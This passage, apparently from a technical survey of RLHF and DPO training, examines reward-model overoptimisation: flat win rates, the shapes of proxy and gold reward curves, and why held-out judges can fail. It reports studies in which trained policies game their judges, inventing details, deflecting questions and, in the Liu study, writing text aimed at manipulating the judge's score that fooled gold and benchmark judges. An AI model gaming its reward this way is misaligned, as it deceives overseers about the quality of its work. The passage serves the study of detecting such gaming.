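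It is much less clear how often trained policies form cycles in practice. Zhou and colleagues call their oracle non-transitive because of the reversal between MPO and Nash-MD described earlier. That reversal is inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it isn't a cycle. In direct comparisons, the policies from all six methods and the reference policy fall into one consistent order. The results of Munos and colleagues contain a cycle of three models, but two of the win rates are 50.1% and the other is 51.1%, so the cycle could easily be noise. Developers can check their own runs for cycles by comparing several late checkpoints directly with one another.

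### Gains and losses that cancel out

A win rate also stays flat if the policy wins new comparisons as fast as it loses old ones. Two checkpoints could both score 62% even though a tenth of the verdicts changed between them, half in each direction. Counting these changes takes no extra judging if both checkpoints were evaluated on the same prompts. Some verdicts would change from random sampling alone, so a developer should compare the count with the number that change when one checkpoint answers the prompts twice.

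In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked policies that kept changing while the score stayed flat. They borrow the term "rent" from economics, where it means income earned without creating value, and use it for training-judge reward that true quality doesn't support.

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on the same conversations and built a proxy reward model from each. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, which had a correlation of 0.925. Both proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons, but the Qwen proxy got less data so that each proxy agreed with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out pairs. Each fine-tuned model then trained as a policy against each proxy for 600 steps with a KL penalty, with three runs for each of the four combinations.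 Every ten steps, the policy answered 500 test prompts and all the reward models scored the answers.

To measure how much of the progress was real, they put proxy and gold scores on the same scale and defined

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score).

If the proxy score rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.5, the index is 0.25, because a quarter of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in the gold score. An index of one means that the gold score did not rise at all, and an index above one means that it fell.

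In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy score kept rising. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The index covers all gains since the start of training, so it understates the imbalance late in the run. Measured only from step 370, it would be close to one, because almost none of the later proxy gain was matched by a gain in the gold score.

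The plateau may have begun before step 370, because the highest point on a flat, noisy curve falls more or less at random. But noise doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the proxy score rose steadily. Nor does a ceiling, since the gold curve shows average scores, not a win rate. The policy was still changing in ways that did not raise the average gold score on those prompts.

### Similar scores, opposite habits

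Wang and colleagues then tested what the policies had learned. They asked 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of an invented law. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, recorded whether the policy answered the factual questions and whether it made up details about the imaginary items. These are the results before training and at step 600:

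| Policy and proxy | Capture index | Made up details | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 83% → 97% | 10% → 10% | 41% → 35% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.43 | 83% → 17% | 10% → 67% | 41% → 21% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 95% → 100% | 21% → 10% | 35% → 30% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 95% → 30% | 21% → 98% | 35% → 2% |

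The two Qwen policies have almost the same capture index but behave in opposite ways. One answers nearly everything and invents details where it lacks the facts, while the other often explains how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The proxies account for much of the difference. The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the starting models' answers. The Llama proxy gave invented details no such advantage in the Qwen model's answers, and it scored deflection higher in the trained policy's answers.

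A habit that the proxies did not reward hardly changed. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response adopted a user's mistaken suggestion. Among responses that committed to either the right answer or the suggested wrong one, the tendency to follow the user stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level in every combination.

None of this shows that the policies acquired these habits during the plateau. The authors kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so the probes compare the start of training with step 600. Much of the change may have come while the gold score was still rising. The evidence on formatting is more informative about timing because they could measure it throughout training. They removed the lists and headings from the responses of policies trained with a Qwen model and a Qwen proxy, then scored the text again. Formatting accounted for 35%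 of the unsupported gain at step 600, but its contribution at step 100 was negative. This comparison still doesn't show how much of that change came before step 370 and how much came after.

The gold curve could not have clearly shown the rise in invented details, because its test prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist. In the starting models, invented answers had gold scores 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower than honest ones. If every test prompt asked about something that doesn't exist, a rise in invention from 83% to 97% would by itself lower the average gold score by 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations. The drop would be much smaller on ordinary prompts, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide it.

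Wang and colleagues attribute the flat gold score to the KL penalty. With the penalty at a fifth of its usual weight, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. With the penalty at two or ten times its usual weight, the drop was at most 0.007. The evidence is limited, since the stronger penalties had one run each and drops in the main experiment ranged from zero to 0.10. The usual penalty also did not keep the policies close to where they started. By step 600, the Qwen policies were 112 and 119 nats from their starting point, and the Llama policies were 179 and 261 nats from theirs.

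The authors also tested whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same model family. Before any optimisation, proxies overrated their own family's responses by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations compared with other proxies. But among policies at the same KL divergence of 4 nats, sharing a family changed the capture index by only 0.002 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.10). A constant bias like this can't produce a false plateau. The amount of proxy training data mattered more. With best-of-64 sampling, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

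A further experiment showed that the policy could reach a higher gold score than its plateau. When the Qwen policy trained directly on the gold score for the same 600 steps, it finished 2.24 standard deviations above the reference average, compared with 1.67 under the Qwen proxy. Training on the gold score would be expected to raise it, so the authors also used two Gemma 4 judges to compare each final policy with the starting model. The gold-trained policy won 75.7% of these comparisons, and the proxy-trained policy won 66.6%.

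## Does true quality level off, or peak and then fall?

When a policy keeps changing after its win rate has flattened, its true quality may have levelled off or may have passed its peak. More training wastes money if quality is level, but makes the model worse if quality is falling, in which case the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the sign of overoptimisation is that the judge's score rises while independently measured quality falls. The paper adds that an exploit can also raise the score without changing quality. If score and quality are measured on the same scale, the gap between them grows as fast as the score when quality is level, and faster when quality is falling.

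### The laws of 2022 and their peaks

In their 2022 experiments with a six-billion-parameter gold model, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R = d(α − βd)
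- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, α sets how quickly it rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in earlier sections.)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a height of β exp(α/β − 1).

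Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of training, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger judges delayed the peak. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the judge's size, while β shrank smoothly as the judge grew. Since β appears in an exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data also helped, but only if the data were new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over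 8,000 comparisons did much better.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small judge picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the judge's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was the highest of the three.

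### Why a peak looks like a plateau

Take an invented best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Distance d | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Samples per prompt (n) | 6 | 34 | 150 | 860 | 22,000 | 24 million |
| Gold score | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 1.0, but it stays at or above 0.96 from d = 1.6 to d = 2.4, while the KL divergence more than doubles and the number of samples rises 25-fold. If gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of one, the gold win rate against the starting policy stays between 75% and 76% over this range. On 805 prompts, such a win rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the peak would look like a plateau.

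The values of α and β don't affect this flatness. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score is within 4% of its maximum whenever d is within 20% of the peak distance. The peak is even broader under the formula for reinforcement learning. If u is the policy's distance divided by the peak distance, the gold score is u(1 − log u) times its maximum. The score stays within 4% of the maximum from u = 0.73 to u = 1.30, and the KL divergence roughly triples over that range.

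Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would then be within 4% of its best from about step 730 to step 1,300, and a developer who stopped anywhere in that range would lose very little. By about step 2,700 the score would be back where it started, so a developer who mistook the plateau for convergence and kept training could lose the run's entire gain.

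A strong enough KL penalty changes this by stopping the policy from moving further away. The gold score then stays where it was when the policy stopped, which may be before the peak or well past it. According to the formula, a policy that settles at twice the peak distance keeps 61% of the best gold score. Its curve would be stable even though an earlier checkpoint would be much better.

### The same hump without a reward model

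DPO and related methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimise anyway, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and tried three losses. All three depend on the margin m, which measures how far training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, multiplied by the penalty weight:

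| Method | Loss for a margin m | Effect of a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | A wider margin still lowers the loss |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | A wider margin raises the loss |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | A wider margin makes no difference |

Each combination of loss and model size had runs with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones from the dataset.

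For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Repeating the same examples can't explain a fall that starts so early. A preference for long summaries doesn't fully explain it either, because correcting for length changed the curve but the win rate still rose and then fell.

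Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from this experiment which law describes these methods.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how weakly the preference pairs constrain the policy. As in the earlier example of a third, terrible answer, a policy can move most of its probability to responses that nobody has rated without raising its loss. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so almost all responses are unrated. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

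How far quality fell after its peak varied with the training method and model size. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. These results are evidence that overoptimisation isn't inevitable, though all of these models are small by current standards.

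These runs also show that a moderate fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, a warning sign from an earlier section, doesn't prove that training has damaged the model. The win rate first improved as that likelihood fell, and declined only after it had fallen a long way.

### When the preference data run out

A plateau may also mean that the policy has learned everything its preference data can teach it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, works out how much improvement M comparisons can support. In its model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The policy may move at most K nats from a starting policy that takes no account of reward. Its average gain is then at most

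σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. For any positive number t, moving K nats raises the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward response among those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that response is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

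In an invented case with 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data limit is 3.9σ and takes over at a budget of 7.6 nats. Moving the policy further can't raise that limit, so a developer on this kind of plateau would gain nothing from more training. Doubling the number of comparisons with data of the same kind would raise the limit by only about 4%. The paper recommends setting the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

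The proof also helps explain why quality levels off in some cases and falls in others. It uses an ideal judge whose score for each response is the expected true reward, given the comparisons. Under this judge, any policy's average score equals its average true reward. A larger KL budget can only raise the best achievable score, so true quality may stop rising but can't fall. A fall therefore requires a judge that scores some responses higher than the data support. Ordinary reward models can easily do this, because their training doesn't force them to give unfamiliar responses an average score.

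In the experiment, a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters served as gold, and the training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the researchers found the highest gold score that any degree of optimisation could reach on 128 new prompts, then checked how this peak grew with M. These are the fits for the smallest judge with best-of-n sampling:

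| Peak gain grows with | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M fits almost as well. The difference in fit was significant for the two larger judges but not for the smallest. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits became slightly worse and log M did marginally better for the smallest judge.

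The experiment has other limits. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and all labels came from the gold model. The fits describe the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the advice about the KL budget.

### Higher marks from the judge, lower marks from gold

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, gives a clear example of true quality falling during real policy training. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from the gold judge's labels, and each then labelled new pairs of stories from a policy during online DPO. The researchers saved stories from the policy every ten steps and later turned each judge's comparisons into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

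In one run, the policy and its training judge each had four billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These ratings imply that the step-460 policy would beat the step-320 policy 72% of the time according to the training judge, but 15% of the time according to gold.

A win rate against a weak opponent would have hidden even the apparent progress. If the training judge had rated the opponent 800 points below the policy at step 320, the policy's win rate would have risen only from 99.0% to 99.6%. A developer would have seen a plateau while the gold rating fell steeply.

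The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Step 320 was the highest point on a noisy curve, so its rating is probably somewhat too high. The size also depends on the end point, since the gold rating dropped from 577 at step 450 to 502 at step 460. Even at step 450, the rating was 226 points below its peak.

Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict ("Thinking" judges), while others gave only the verdict ("Answer-Only" judges). The Thinking judges agreed with gold more often on human-written stories at every size. Surprisingly, the policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 points across all eight. Gold ratings then fell by an average of 60 points from peak to finish under Answer-Only judges, compared with 130 under Thinking judges.

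Accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality, even among versions of the same judge. A Thinking judge that matched gold on 79.2% of test pairs trained a better policy than a later version that matched it on 82.3%. The test pairs were stories by people, but during training the judge had to compare stories by a changing policy, and a judge can get better at comparing the first kind while getting worse at comparing the second. It also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong, because some wrong labels push the policy in more harmful directions than others.

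Larger judges generally helped. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719. The best six combinations of policy and judge all peaked between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the main evaluation window, so it isn't clear whether their ratings would have levelled off or declined.

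The comparison between the two kinds of judge supports only cautious conclusions. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and each setting had a single run. The gold judge was an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so it may favor the same stories as the Answer-Only judges, and a policy could also earn high gold ratings without writing better stories. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it chose the Answer-Only group's story in 42, which is close to chance. Stories with high gold ratings were also obviously repetitive in some cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only checkpoint began with the same line.

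### New labels between rounds

If true quality falls because the judge scores unfamiliar responses wrongly, one remedy is to label those responses and retrain the judge. In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train a policy against it.

Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover an equal share of a total distance d, and α and β stay the same throughout. The gold score is then

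R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k higher than after one round covering the same distance. For a fixed distance, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, a third round adds 0.41βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd. The formula therefore predicts diminishing returns, though it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, training judges of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of seven billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most configurations used eight random seeds. With each round, the training judge moved closer to the gold model, and the best gold score at a given KL divergence improved. For most variants, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every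 variant after four.

The benefit was greatest far from the starting policy. Beyond a distance of about 200 nats, first-round policies collapsed to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive scores. They did so even when the judge learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so choosing the right responses to label helped even without more labels. Training the judge on all earlier comparisons as well worked best.

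Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint often couldn't recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new judge can correct the reward, but by then the policy's responses may be so alike that it has few better ones to learn from.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of gold and training-judge scores. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then moved apart again at high KL divergence. Average scores can therefore make a judge look better aligned than it is. The researchers note that the cycle would be stable if retraining the judge on its own policy's responses returned the same judge. The known conditions for steady progress towards such a point require that small changes in the judge cause only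 small changes in the policy, and PPO doesn't ensure this. Gains that level off across rounds are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that the judge and policy have reached a stable point.

### What separates a level curve from a fall

Best-of-n sampling illustrates the difference. Suppose we rank a model's possible responses by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank u. As n grows, the chosen response comes from ever closer to rank 1. If quality is bounded and g changes smoothly near rank 1, the quality curve must eventually level off at g(1), the average quality of the responses the judge scores highest. Depending on the shape of g, quality may rise steadily to that level, or peak above it and then fall.

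In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible paths for the curve: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. The curve changes direction at most once if quality, g, does so as the judge's score rises, but it can rise, dip and rise again if g does. They state their theorem, that the curve changes direction at most once, for any bounded true reward, which is too general.

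Suppose g(u) = u − ½u⁹⁹. Quality then improves with the judge's score up to about the 96th percentile, but the judge's very favourite responses are no better than average:

| Samples per prompt (n) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

This curve is flat near its peak at 15 samples and again at the bottom. A developer who checked quality only at 1,000 samples and above would find it nearly level, after almost all of the gain had been lost.

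The heavy-tailed errors described earlier can also bring average quality back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. Capping the KL divergence may not prevent it, because a policy's divergence can stay constant while its exploits become more extreme and its other responses get worse.

There is a similar condition for policy training. Consider the best policies for a fixed reward as the KL penalty weakens, and let λ be one divided by the penalty weight. On each prompt, the rate at which true quality changes with λ is

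covariance of true quality and judge's score,

computed over the current policy's responses to that prompt. Quality rises while the judge still tends to score the policy's better responses higher. It levels off if the judge gives all the responses the same score, or if the remaining differences in score have nothing to do with quality. It falls once the judge tends to prefer the worse ones. Real training follows this path only roughly, but the condition explains how the gold curve in the rent-seeking study could stay flat while the training judge's score kept rising.

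True quality is clearly more likely to level off with a judge trained on recent responses from the same policy, a larger judge, or a KL penalty strong enough to stop the policy near the peak. It is more likely to peak and then fall with a fixed set of preference pairs, a small or overconfident judge, or a long run with little restraint on the policy.

Evidence on the effect of the penalty's strength is mixed, however. Weak penalties led to early declines in the offline runs of Rafailov and colleagues. In the generative-reward-model study, which used online DPO, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating, 1122 compared with about 380 for the strongest. New labels throughout training may have made a weak penalty safer. Those runs were also short, with the last evaluation at step 260, so the rating might still fall with longer training.

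Results on policy size also conflict. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to decline. But under the four-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the eight-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 130, the four-billion-parameter one at step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. A larger policy may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, so a safe stopping point for a small model may be too late for a large one.

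Developers can estimate which side of the peak a policy is on, without training it further, by sampling two responses to each prompt from the current checkpoint and asking trusted raters which is better. If the raters agree with the training judge on clearly more than half of the pairs, further optimisation should still help. Agreement near 50% suggests a level stretch or a peak, and agreement below 50% suggests that quality is already falling. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% agreement from 50%.

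## Is a judge kept out of training an independent check?

Developers often check a training judge's scores against those of a held-out judge, which supplies no reward. If the policy is exploiting a quirk of the training judge, scores from a held-out judge without that quirk should rise little or not at all. If both judges' scores rise and then level off together, developers usually conclude that the improvement was real.

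A policy trained to satisfy a list of criteria will almost certainly score better on that list. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore also scores the policy's answers with two judges from different model families, neither of which uses the list. The paper argues that a policy couldn't raise these scores merely by exploiting its reward.

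*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps. It points out that a constant bias in either judge can't make one curve fall while the other rises, so diverging curves are good evidence that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a shared error that grows during training raises both curves.

### How a shared error affects the check

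The earlier formula for noisy scores extends to two judges. Write X for true quality, Z₁ for the training judge's error and Z₂ for the held-out judge's. Suppose all three are normally distributed and neither error is related to quality. If selecting for high training scores raises the average training score by g, then

rise in quality = g × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z₁))

rise in held-out score = g × (Var(X) + Cov(Z₁, Z₂)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z₁)).

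If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the held-out score rises by exactly as much as quality. The held-out judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold.

Suppose all three variances are 1 and the training score rises by two points. Quality then rises by one point, and so does the held-out score if the judges' errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out score rises by 1.5 points. Later in training, the policy's responses may be equal in quality and differ only in how much the judges overrate them. With the same correlation, the held-out score would then rise half as fast as the training score while quality stayed level.

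### How often judges make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlations on pairs of responses with trusted labels. They converted each average correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number. These are their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test set for judges:

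| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors, even though they came from three different companies. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong the other is also wrong 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

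The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. At the average error rates for the two groups, a frontier judge would repeat about 14% of a small judge's mistakes, only slightly above its overall error rate of 11%. A strong held-out judge is therefore a fairly good check on a weak training judge, but a much poorer check on a strong one.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision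 models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language-model judges, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Large panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per question. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and at the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

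A developer who counts each panel member's vote as a separate observation will also find too many significant differences. In one category of prompts, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

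These studies used ordinary text. Optimisation can make the problem worse by producing more of the responses that judges jointly overrate.

### Mistakes that carry over to other judges

In the self-training experiment described earlier, Zhou also gave the policy's answers to judges that had played no part in training. The policy's accuracy stayed at about 20%, but every judge accepted more of its wrong answers after one round of training:

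| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% |

These figures imply that the Gemma judge's overall acceptance rate rose from about 81% to 93%. A developer using it as a held-out check would have seen a clear improvement that didn't exist. The Llama judge would have shown a false gain of only about five points.

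Training produced new shared mistakes as well as repeating old ones. After training, the Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted 255 wrong answers that they hadn't unanimously accepted before. For 117 of those 255 questions, none of the three had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

Zhou then rewarded the policy only when all three judges accepted an answer. A held-out 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% afterwards, again with no change in accuracy. This is probably because satisfying several judges at once pushes a policy towards the errors they share, which another judge is also likely to make. Using more judges for the reward can therefore leave a developer with fewer independent ones for evaluation.

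### Policies that satisfied both judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a second judge failing. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of them gave only a score, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

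The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies against the smaller judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, the check worked. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell steeply, so comparing the two curves would have revealed the problem. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did any of the four KL penalties tried with that judge.

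Policies trained with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters ended with very high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. The gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. By the usual argument for a held-out judge, this would be real improvement.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the four-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently wrote text aimed at getting a high score from the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to manipulate the score. The researchers revised those instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

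The same policy also did well on the second version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with an opponent's. It scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones. It had also learned to target the judge.

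The benchmark result is especially worrying because GPT-4.1 had supplied no rewards or labels, used different prompts, and compared responses instead of scoring them one at a time. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. The two Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, so a policy that does well with one judge doesn't always do well with another.

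The late jump in the gold score also makes the plateau harder to interpret. A developer who mistook the slow stretch for convergence and stopped training would have missed what looked like the best part of the run, but would probably have avoided a useless policy. The second judge's high scores made continuing to train look like the better decision when it was the wrong one.

### Which training judges produced these policies

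Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judge to find out why reasoning judges led to such high gold scores. Agreement in this table is a reliability coefficient multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Also fell |
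| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Also fell |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, trained on its medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, but below the two judges below |
| 4B, trained on its long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, trained on its long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

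Three of these judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at about 86, yet led to very different gold curves. This matches the earlier finding that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding.

Policies trained with the smaller judges reached very high gold scores only if those judges had learned from the gold judge's long reasoning. Training with an unmodified Qwen3 4B that reasoned before scoring produced little improvement, and policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually declined. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges benefit from detailed supervision of their reasoning as well as their scores.

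The same results suggest that the gold judge became a less independent check as the training judge learned to imitate it more closely. When a training judge copies only the gold judge's scores, it can have weaknesses of its own, and the gold judge can expose a policy that exploits them. If it also copies the reasoning, it may acquire more of the gold judge's weaknesses. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because it didn't directly measure whether the two judges made the same errors on the policies' outputs. Either way, an oracle isn't held out if its labels were used to train the training judge.

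### Judges compared with people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could replace people in experiments on preference training. The researchers built a pool of 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. The pool evaluated each policy by its win rate against Davinci003, so Davinci003 was both an annotator and the opponent. For training labels, the researchers used the same pool but reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate inconsistent human raters.

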